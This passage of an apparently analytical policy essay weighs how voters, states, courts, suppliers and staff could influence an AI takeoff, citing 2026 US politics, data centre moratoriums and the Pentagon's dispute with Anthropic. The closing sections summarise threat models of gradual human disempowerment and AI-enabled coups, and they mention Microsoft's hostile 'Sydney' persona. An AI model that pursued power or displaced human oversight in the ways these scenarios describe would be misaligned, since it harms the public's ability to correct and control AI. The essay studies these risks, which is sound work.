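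The fear of losing votes changed some politicians' positions before anyone voted. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had called his state the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. His reversal is one of the year's clearest cases of public influence, but Public Citizen found that the state still issued some permits after his announcement. Abbott lost the election anyway.

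The election sent at least one experienced legislator to the House, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and the broader bill that the governor vetoed.

### The White House accord

Trump's position also shifted slightly. On 22 September he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that he seemed not to know the word's technical meaning, since he had just ordered officials to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". A week later he signed a safety accord with leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business.

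*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord between Trump and six AI companies as voluntary. The accord recommends four layers of protection: internal controls against risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and unintended actions by AI; a team inside the company that monitors those controls; an independent board committee that oversees the team; and outside auditors who assess the company's safety. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the accord has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalty for a company that ignores it.

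Eastland links the accord to the approaching election and to voters' distrust of AI. This is plausible, because Trump had dismissed talk of catastrophe as a hoax earlier that month and some of his officials had been suspicious of outside evaluators. But several of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluation. For them the accord endorsed an existing commitment, so it is poor evidence that voters changed any company's behaviour. The accord states that writing its recommendations into law may make sense later.

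### The fight over state laws

The public's clearest legislative success so far may be that Congress did not pre-empt, or override, the states' AI rules with federal law. Large technology companies have lobbied for a federal standard that would do this, and their supporters argue that fifty sets of rules would slow innovation. Critics worry that a weak national law would override stronger state protections. The only American laws aimed specifically at catastrophic risk from advanced models are state laws, so a broad pre-emption without federal replacements would leave almost no binding rules.

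The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a broad proposal to pre-empt state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Trump then tried to bypass Congress. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants from states that kept them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition from both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order could not block states.

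The order achieved little in its first months. The Justice Department set up a task force to sue states, but several other agencies had yet to deliver their parts of the plan, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The White House released a four-page framework in March 2026, but it did not pre-empt any state laws, and states continued to legislate.

Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a compromise in the House in June 2026 that would block state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress had passed it that month, it could have blocked those laws until June 2029, by which time a takeoff that began when Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder might already have finished. After the election, Trahan began rewriting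 the pair's main bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the change.

The public usually does best when it only needs a proposal to fail, as it did here. It is harder to tell whether public opinion stopped this one, because state officials have their own reasons to defend their powers and would probably have fought pre-emption even if voters had been indifferent.

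### Bills that would reach a takeoff

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), it would also ban "AI building AI", the feedback loop behind most forecasts of a fast takeoff. Companies would need a government charter to build advanced AI, and regulators could inspect their premises and systems and question their staff. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could have to hand over its technology for destruction. Some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)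 said it was unlikely to pass in the Congress of the time.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys the other pending bills. Several would apply to AI that a company uses only internally, which most existing rules barely cover.

| Measure | What it would do during a takeoff | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban AI that builds AI and pause the most advanced development | Before both houses |
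| FRONTIER Act | Let the Commerce Secretary suspend development or internal use that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Before the House, with 11 co-sponsors, while Trahan rewrites it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers able to shut systems down, and let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Before the House |
| White House accord | Recommend internal controls and outside audits | Signed, but voluntary |

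The FRONTIER Act could work fastest, since an official could issue an order without waiting for Congress or a trial. But the Commerce Secretary would have to find out about the danger and be willing to act. The president can fire the Secretary, so the power might go unused under a president who wanted to encourage superintelligence. Trahan's rewrite would help the Secretary find out, because it adds disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

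### What Congress has done since the election

The new members do not take office until January, and the old Congress has had only a month to react. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill, not yet passed, that would change federal permitting and protect other electricity customers from the costs of data centres. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

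Leaders of both parties also want to add chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The immediate causes were a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and anger at how the administration had policed exports, and voters' feelings about AI had little influence.

The measures with the most momentum therefore deal with electricity costs and a foreign rival, and neither would do much to slow a takeoff inside an American company. This focus fits the polls, in which voters objected most to the effects they could see. Congress appears to be responding to the public's most prominent complaint, which is a sign that the public has influence, but on an issue other than a takeoff.

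Anything stronger would have to survive a possible presidential veto. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that this threat should push Congress towards light regulation. The Cato Institute, which published the article, favours free markets and welcomes that result, but the number of votes needed to override a veto doesn't depend on that view. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. With the same Democratic support, getting past a Senate filibuster would take four Republican senators.

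The Senate's 73 votes on the data centre bill show that such large majorities are possible on some AI-related questions. Congress can also attach a measure to a bill that the president needs, as it may do with the chip restrictions. Trump may also change his mind again. But Republicans would find it much harder to support a binding pause on AI development than cheaper electricity.

Congressional committees can investigate without the president's signature. From January, Democrats will control every committee in both houses, and Senator Ed Markey has promised a large number of subpoenas. These could bring out evidence about internal AI systems that companies now report only in confidence, if at all. But a company can contest a subpoena in court, and a committee that learned of a takeoff could not stop it on its own.

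States may act more quickly. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. An attorney general can sue under existing laws, as California's did over the Hugging Face attack.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most forceful government action against a leading developer in 2026 came from the executive branch, and voters had not asked for it. The Defense Department had used Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025 under a policy that limited certain uses. In September 2025, the department demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

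On 4 March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

Anthropic challenged two Pentagon designations in separate courts, with opposite results. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down one and ruled that the Pentagon had violated the company's freedom of speech. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical system might fail when needed, because Anthropic had built restrictions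 into Claude that stopped it from doing some tasks government users requested. The majority also thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling would let officials threaten any contractor that refused their demands. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

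The dispute shows that the US government has leverage over even the strongest developers. It could seriously harm one by sending a notice, without a new law. A president who wanted to slow a takeoff might find similar tools in procurement or national security law, although judges would have to decide what those laws allow.

But the public did not control this leverage, and the state's ability to coerce a company is little evidence that citizens can direct the state. Citizens had no vote on the terms the Pentagon demanded. One of the two limits Anthropic was defending protected Americans from surveillance. If most Americans wanted that limit, the government was using its power against their wishes, and if most did not, its position matched theirs only by coincidence.

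The cost has not made Anthropic drop its two restrictions either, and METR found that the company's AI progress sped up during the same period. Losing customers may hurt a developer without slowing its research, especially if investors and other customers still fund it well.

Judges could check the executive, but slowly. The California ruling came 176 days after the designations, and the Washington ruling came after 205. If a one-year takeoff had begun on the day of the designations, the first ruling would have come about a week before the halfway point and the second about three weeks after it. A three-month takeoff would have ended before either ruling. Courts also rule only on the questions brought to them. These judges had to decide whether the Pentagon had treated a supplier lawfully, not whether the supplier should be building superintelligence.

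### How much time voters would need

Voters may have begun to influence policy in 2026. Within a few months of the Hugging Face attack, a president who scoffed at the danger had endorsed outside audits, a governor had reversed himself and a donor had withdrawn. Several members of Congress had written bills that would have seemed extreme a year earlier. The lack of a federal law by December is weak evidence against voters' influence, because even California's fairly quick SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found in September that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but unlikely to do it quickly.

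If the reading is right, a law could still take effect in time for most takeoffs, provided that Congress starts early. Suppose the new Congress introduces a bill in January 2027 and a takeoff begins around May 2028, Kokotajlo's median estimate. A law that moved at SB 53's pace would be in force by January 2028, before the takeoff began. One that moved at the pace of New York's RAISE Act would not be in force until October 2028, after a three-month takeoff had ended and just before the halfway point of a one-year takeoff.

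A less hopeful reading is that wide concern has produced many statements and very little binding law, and that this will continue while the current president can veto bills and direct the agencies that would enforce them. The next president takes office in January 2029. If a federal law took a year from then, it would take effect in January 2030, eight months after the end of a one-year takeoff that began in May 2028. If the takeoff instead lasted five years, the law would take effect about ten months before the halfway point in November 2030, which would leave some time to enforce it.

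This conclusion is weaker if timelines are later. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives a 40% chance that no Automated Coder will exist by January 2030. In that case, even a three-month takeoff would begin after the next president's first year in office.

The record so far on federal limits to AI development better fits the less hopeful reading. Voters have changed what politicians promise faster than most observers expected, but most of the promises politicians have acted on concern data centres. State governments are the main exception, because they already have binding laws and, after November, more officials who campaigned on using their powers.

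## What AI developers need from outsiders

Voters who cannot get a law through Congress may still control something that an AI developer needs. In 2026 a township in Pennsylvania delayed a large data centre by pausing new applications before the builder had filed one. Developers depend on outsiders for land, permits, electricity, chips, capital, paying users and skilled staff, and chipmakers depend on a few suppliers of machines. Anyone who can withhold one of these inputs has leverage, as long as the developer can't get it elsewhere and feels the loss before the point of no return.

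Losing some outside supplies affects a developer much sooner than losing others. A data centre stops soon after losing electricity, but it can run for years without new chips.

| Input | Who can withhold it | When a developer would feel the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Local and state governments | After 12 to 18 months, the usual time to build a data centre |
| Electricity for a running site | Grid operators, utilities and governments | Within hours or days, when backup power runs out |
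| Access to a running data centre | The company that operates it, or a government that can give it orders | At once |
| New chips | Chipmakers and the governments that license exports | Within months, but only as slower growth |
| Chip-making machines | ASML and the Dutch government | After years, or sooner if they also withhold maintenance |
| Capital | Lenders and shareholders | When the developer's cash runs low |
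| Revenue | Users and business customers | When the developer's cash runs low |
| Skilled staff | The staff themselves | Within days, until AI can do their work |

A software-driven takeoff would run on chips that developers had already installed, so refusing them a new site or chip shipment cannot stop a takeoff that lasts a few months. At most, refusing early enough can reduce the computing power available when the takeoff begins.

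### Local opposition to data centres

Permits are the input that ordinary Americans have tried hardest to withhold. Local opponents blocked or stalled at least 48 data centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by the firm 10a Labs. They blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, 2026) and 45 worth $68 billion in the second (TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026). Opposition therefore affected more projects in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, although some projects may be counted in both quarters.

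Outright cancellations are rarer. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the research service Heatmap Pro counted at least 25 in 2025, up from six the year before. Those 25 projects would have used 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

Opponents of data centres mainly use moratoriums, which temporarily halt new applications or permits. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) counted more than 54 local moratoriums in May, and another count had passed 300 by the autumn. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium before anyone had proposed to build there, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that runs through 2031, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). On 3 November voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured new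 limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

States have been more hesitant. Maine's legislature passed the country's first statewide moratorium on data centres on 14 April, but the governor vetoed it ten days later (Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026)). In June New York's legislature approved a one-year pause on permits for data centres above 20 megawatts, according to a memo by the North Dakota Legislature (2026). In July Governor Kathy Hochul ordered her own one-year pause, which covers data centres of 50 megawatts or more and exempts existing facilities and permits (EC&M's *New York Imposes First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*).

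Texas acted fastest. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's grid, and the grid operator, ERCOT, paused approvals the same day. In September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits. *Texas Large Loads*, in The National Law Review, reports that the agency was issuing them again by 16 November, before ERCOT had finished the audit. The first permit after the freeze appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). ERCOT's pause matters more to most projects, because a permit is of little use without a grid connection, and by the end of November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted it.

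### Why so little construction stopped

All this activity has barely reduced the computing power that builders expect to finish. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, checked each active moratorium against the records of thousands of projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that the moratoriums covered areas with about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres but were likely to delay only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to open in the United States in 2027, a forecast that had hardly changed in a year. At that rate, builders would add 2.3 gigawatts about every three weeks.

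A moratorium delays a data center's opening only if it covers the site, takes effect before the permit is issued, and lasts past the date the builder would otherwise have started work. Few moratoriums meet all three conditions. Michigan's 45 moratoriums affect almost no planned capacity, and Google is building there on land already zoned for data processing. The moratorium in Brownsville, Texas, does not cover SpaceX's site because the city had removed the land from its limits. The Pennsylvania township succeeded because it acted before the builder, NorthPoint, filed its application, but NorthPoint has not given up and expects a decision next year.

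These findings conflict less than they seem to with Data Center Watch's large totals. SemiAnalysis measured only the effect of moratoriums on when computing power would become available. Data Center Watch counts every project that local opposition set back, including plans that were years from completion or might never have gone ahead. Such plans are common in Texas, where requests in ERCOT's queue came to 474 gigawatts in August, more than five times the grid's record demand. ERCOT placed only 66 gigawatts in the top tier of its first study.

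Shortages have caused more delay than protesters have. The analysts Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the American AI data centres due in 2026 would be late or cancelled, mainly because builders could not get enough power or electrical equipment (Sims, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, 2026). In February, Sightline had only nine cancelled projects in its database (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). The credit rating agency Moody's considered the shortage of chips a more serious near-term limit than local opposition.

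The chip shortage weakens the case for blocking sites. A developer with more buildings than chips can move its chips elsewhere when it loses a building, but if buildings and power are scarcer than chips, the loss leaves chips idle. There is also some evidence that buildings and power are scarcer. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that only 1.4% of data centre space in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026.

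Next year could be different, because several of the governors elected in November promised to halt data centre construction. One of them is Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia, where the Atlanta area has more construction under way than anywhere else in the country. It is unclear whether her planned executive order would survive in court, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (2026). Goldman Sachs estimates that moratoriums could delay up to 45% of planned American data centres (Sunnucks, *Data center diaspora*). That would be a far larger effect than SemiAnalysis found, but "planned" again includes many projects that will never be built.

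### Where the builders went

Builders have mostly responded by building elsewhere. Oxford Economics' *Tech companies shift metro strategy for new data centers* (2026) found that many were choosing less populated areas to avoid protests and rising utility costs. Others enlarge campuses where they already have approval, or build their own power plants so they don't need the grid. Chevron is building one such plant for a Microsoft data centre in Texas.

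Builders sometimes go ahead despite local opposition. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began within weeks. State law often protects approved projects from later local decisions. New limits can also make existing data centres more valuable, because their owners face fewer new competitors.

Builders can also leave the country. Google's parent company announced a $15 billion data centre programme in Malaysia the day after the midterms, though it must have started planning a programme that large long before the vote. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it was looking abroad to reduce its dependence on the United States. A consultant Sunnucks interviewed expected data centres that train models to leave more readily than those that serve customers, which have to be near their users. If he is right, local opposition could move training,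 the part of AI development that matters most in a takeoff, beyond American voters' influence, though the results would still affect the public.

A national halt would prevent builders from moving between states. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one in March 2026 that would last until Congress passed protections for workers, consumers and the environment. Few people expected it to advance.

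### Construction time and the length of a takeoff

Suppose opponents overcame all of these obstacles, and on the first day of a takeoff every government banned new data centres but let builders finish those already under way. A typical data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Sims, so developers would still receive all the sites they had expected for at least the first year.

| Length of takeoff | Time with less computing power than planned | Part of that time before the halfway point |
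|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None |
| 1 year | None | None |
| 5 years | 42 to 48 months | 12 to 18 months |

A worldwide ban would have no effect on the two shorter takeoffs. In the longest, it would restrict developers for at least 70% of the takeoff, including at least a year before the halfway point, which was the point of no return in the earlier examples.

To affect a shorter takeoff, opponents would have to begin 12 to 18 months before it. If a takeoff starts in May 2028, around Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder, sites where builders break ground between November 2026 and May 2027 would open just in time. Town councils are deciding on some of those sites this winter.

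If the pace of research is proportional to computing power, a developer with 20% less computing power would need 25% more time. A three-month takeoff would last about three weeks longer, a one-year takeoff three months longer, and a five-year takeoff 15 months longer. The 2.3 gigawatts that moratoriums are delaying are about 6% of one year's planned additions, and delaying them would lengthen a three-month takeoff by less than a week.

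Earlier refusals might gain more time by delaying the start of the takeoff, because developers also need computing power to reach the point where AI can automate research. But a shortage gives them a strong reason to make their software more efficient, which would let them run more automated researchers on the chips they had.

A takeoff that needed new hardware would give the public many more opportunities to influence the outcome. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. A developer that needed several such factories would need many outsiders to keep cooperating for years, including those who supply the land, water, power and machines. AI might speed up construction, but the developer would still need permits.

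### Electricity and data centres already running

To stop a takeoff that had already begun, someone would have to turn off running computers. Grid operators and data centre companies can physically do this within minutes, though a large site will have backup generators. It is much less clear who has the legal authority to make them do it.

Texas has partly created such a power. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, introduced obligations for users of 75 megawatts or more to curtail their electricity use, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Applicants have to accept that the grid can cut them off in an emergency. Legislators had electricity shortages in mind, so a governor who used the law to stop an AI project would probably face a court challenge. Abbott's audit order stopped new connections in a day but, as the law firm Linklaters notes, did not affect data centres that were already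 operating.

Industry pressure can also weaken these rules before anyone uses them. In September, when the two Texas pauses were about to overlap, the state's utility regulators adopted softer connection rules than they had proposed in March. They dropped a non-refundable fee and gave projects longer to start drawing power (DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

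One state could cut off only part of a developer's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the campus Oracle is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, had about 618 megawatts running by September. If Texas cut it off, OpenAI could keep working in other states, and a decision by the grid operator would not affect a site with its own power plant.

Cutting the power could also disrupt hospitals, banks and ordinary customers that use the same building. Chan and colleagues propose that governments work out procedures in advance with data centre operators and AI companies for pausing particular AI research jobs while leaving everything else running. Operators that rent chips to a developer are well placed to do this, but they would be unlikely to act without an order. They would lose revenue, and some of the largest are building AI themselves or own shares in the developer.

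The public's fastest way to influence the outcome is therefore indirect, since neither citizens nor most town councils can switch off a data centre. Citizens can elect the people who supervise the grid and press them to decide in advance who may order a shutdown and on what evidence.

### Money, customers and staff

Leading developers spend so much that investors ought to have considerable influence over them. In a trial covered in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, OpenAI's president testified that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. The companies that build data centres rely heavily on borrowing. Those with good credit ratings issued about $240 billion of debt between September 2025 and May 2026, according to Fortune, and the three largest had agreed to another $379 billion of leases that had yet to begin.

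So far investors have supplied more money. In May 2026 Moody's raised its forecast of spending by six large data centre companies to $785 billion for the year and nearly $1 trillion for 2027. Technology shares became volatile after the midterms, and investors worried about debt and politics, but nobody has measured an effect on AI research. A loss of investor confidence could drastically slow a long takeoff. In a short one it would come too late, because three months of computing at OpenAI's 2026 rate costs about $12.5 billion, and a company with that much in the bank could finish a three-month takeoff without raising more. If the company went bankrupt, a new owner could still use its chips.

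A boycott large enough to matter might also speed up research for a while, even as it reduced the money for the next data centre. OpenAI and Anthropic have had too little computing power to meet demand for their products, so when a customer leaves, another can take the freed capacity or the company can use it for research. Anthropic's research, for instance, sped up while the company was losing customers because of the Pentagon's blacklisting.

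The number of users makes a boycott hard to organise. ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users by June 2026, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. If ten million people gave it up in protest, ChatGPT would lose less than 1% of its users.

Staff have forced changes much faster than customers or investors. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He returned within five days. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. Within months Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

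Neither case involved stopping research that a company considered essential. OpenAI's employees wanted the company to continue under the same leader, and its largest investor, Microsoft, supported them. Google gave up one small contract, and the Pentagon could hire another company to do the work. Employees are also part of the developer, so the public can count on them only when they want what the public wants.

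Software engineers at AI developers will lose their leverage at about the time a takeoff begins. Once a developer has an Automated Coder, a strike by its human software engineers would slow it less than losing the AI would. A walkout before then could still delay the developer by months, unless its rivals hired the people who left. Researchers whose judgement AI could not yet match would keep some leverage for longer.

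### The Netherlands and Taiwan

A few countries without leading AI developers control parts of the chip supply that the United States cannot replace quickly. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC uses these machines in Taiwan to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory these chips need.

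Withholding chips would affect developers sooner than withholding building sites, because chips are installed at the end of construction. It could also reduce computing power by much more. SemiAnalysis expects American builders to add more than twice as much capacity in 2027 as in 2026, so many of the chips that would run a takeoff in May 2028 do not exist yet. If a developer's computing power doubled every year, an embargo that began a year before the takeoff would leave it with half of what it had planned, while one that began on the first day of the takeoff would change almost nothing. If the pace of research were proportional to computing power, the earlier embargo would lengthen a three-month takeoff to six months.

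Since 2019 the Dutch government has refused to let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines to China, and Chinese chipmakers have had to use older equipment. The United States had asked for that refusal, and using export controls against American developers would be far riskier. ASML makes a vital part of these machines in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by stopping production there. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for its defence.

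A smaller dispute in 2025 showed how quickly retaliation can work. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars and other products. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch suspended their order after 50 days.

Taiwan has even more to lose. It depends on American weapons and on the expectation of American help if China attacks, and chips are its most important export. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, then suspended them within days. Since it backed down so quickly against South Africa, it is unlikely to stop selling chips to the United States over a danger that the US government does not recognize.

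Taiwan and the Netherlands might be able to attach conditions to their exports, such as requiring developers to report signs of a takeoff or allow inspections of the data centres that receive the chips. These conditions would harm American companies much less than an embargo, and would make outsiders more likely to know when a takeoff has begun. They would have to be in place while developers still needed the next shipment.

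### Europe and the other middle powers

The European Union has leverage over AI developers because they want customers there. Italy used this kind of leverage on its own in 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country at the end of March and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy information and ways for people to object to the use of their data.

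OpenAI met Italy's demands quickly because the changes were inexpensive and it wanted access to the market. Italy had not asked it to stop developing better models. A developer that expected to have superintelligence within months might accept losing European sales until then, and it would not be selling the model doing its research anyway. The EU also has to consider American retaliation. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries that regulate American technology companies.

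"Europe 2031", a scenario published in June 2026, presents Europe's position as much weaker than its wealth suggests. According to Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, it gives Europe 5% of the world's computing power and one leading AI laboratory, and describes regulators barred from using the tools they regulate. The scenario gave Europe until the end of the summer to change course or become irrelevant within a few years. That deadline has passed, but such a precise date was more a call to action than a forecast.

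The 5% figure is still a useful guide to Europe's leverage. If every data centre in Europe shut down on the first day of a takeoff, the world would lose a twentieth of its computing power. Developers that do their research in the United States would lose a smaller share of theirs. Building many more data centres would give European governments authority over more of the machines a takeoff would run on, and make Europe less dependent on American services. It would also add to the computing power available for a takeoff, unless European governments were prepared to turn the machines off.

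Landemore objects that the scenario treats Europeans as an audience for a plan made in Brussels and in boardrooms. Even if European governments gained leverage over developers, their citizens might have no more say in how that leverage was used than Americans had in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Middle powers, which have some influence but less than the United States or China, would be harder to punish if they acted together. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan between them supply machines, optics, materials, memory and finished chips, and a joint embargo would leave American developers with no quick substitute. Landemore suggests that countries that refuse to join a worldwide agreement on AI could lose access to shared safety research and preferential chip supplies.

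But each member of such a coalition would be tempted to leave. Washington could offer one of them a trade deal or a security guarantee, and a company that kept selling during an embargo could charge very high prices. The members would also have to agree on what counted as a takeoff while relying on information from American companies. Negotiating this could easily take more than a year.

The threat of an embargo could work sooner than the embargo itself, since a developer might slow down to protect its future supplies. But the threat is only as strong as the developer's expected need for those supplies. A company planning five years of expansion would have to take it seriously, while one that expected superintelligence within months might decide it needed no more shipments.

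## How AI could remove the public's bargaining power

OpenAI's employees could bring back their chief executive in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. The public has political power for a similar reason. Governments need people to produce goods, pay taxes, staff offices and enforce orders, and those people can threaten to stop. If AI could do all of this, the threat would be empty, even if everyone kept the right to vote, strike and sue.

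### Why rulers need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how much companies and governments depend on people. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments get most of their revenue from taxes on what people earn and buy, which gives them a reason to pay for schools and keep the peace. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to citizens largely because they relied on them for money and soldiers.

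People can deliberately influence governments and companies by voting and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that these institutions' dependence on people does even more to keep them in line with what people want, and that we overlook this dependence because every society has had it. Their claim is hard to check for the same reason.

Even dictators depend on soldiers and police, any of whom can refuse an order. A ruler who treats the population badly enough may lose their support, since they come from that population. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several commanders refused orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says this probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Martial law lasted about six hours, and few laws, elections or court cases work that fast.

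Refusing to help gives people bargaining power only when their help is needed. Soldiers could refuse to help the owner of a superintelligence take over the government, but a company can build a superintelligence without their help.

### How the need for people could end

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that lets faster and cheaper AI decide, and a state that relies on human officials and officers falls behind a rival that doesn't. Each replacement makes sense for whoever makes it, but together they remove the reasons that companies and governments had to look after people. The process doesn't require anyone to plot against the public or any AI to turn on its makers.

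*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how the same pressure could affect a large company. At first the company stops hiring juniors because AI does their work. As existing staff are promoted or leave, the junior levels empty. A recession or a bad quarter then gives managers an excuse for layoffs, which move up the hierarchy until only the top executives remain. In a few companies, the board replaces them too. Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative, and say that regulation, unions or skeptical investors could slow the earlier ones.

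Drago and Laine call what happens next the "intelligence curse". Powerful organisations invest in people both because people bring in money and because they can threaten those organisations' hold on power. AI would end the first reason and weaken the second. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a government that gained no revenue from educated workers would have less reason to fund schools. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the share from taxes on AI companies approached those oil shares, the curse would be under way.

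Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would not solve the problem, because it would make citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed their money. People living on these payments would have to worry about losing them. Meanwhile, the companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. The public's loss of economic influence can therefore lead to a loss of political influence, which makes the economic loss harder to reverse.

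The third part of the argument, after the economy and the state, is culture. Ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them used to die out with those communities. AI could invent and spread ideas without depending on any human community doing well, and could test millions of messages to find the most persuasive. The public's bargaining power would depend on whether people could still work out what they wanted and act on it together.

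The evidence here is thin. One of the early examples Kulveit and colleagues give is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. So many people wrote about Sydney that later models trained on those texts can slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can spread because AI reproduces it easily, but Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm.

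### Coups that need almost nobody

A small group could also take power deliberately. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army did not intervene. Established democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their fellow soldiers to be. Davidson and his co-authors think AI much more advanced than today's could get around that loyalty in three ways.

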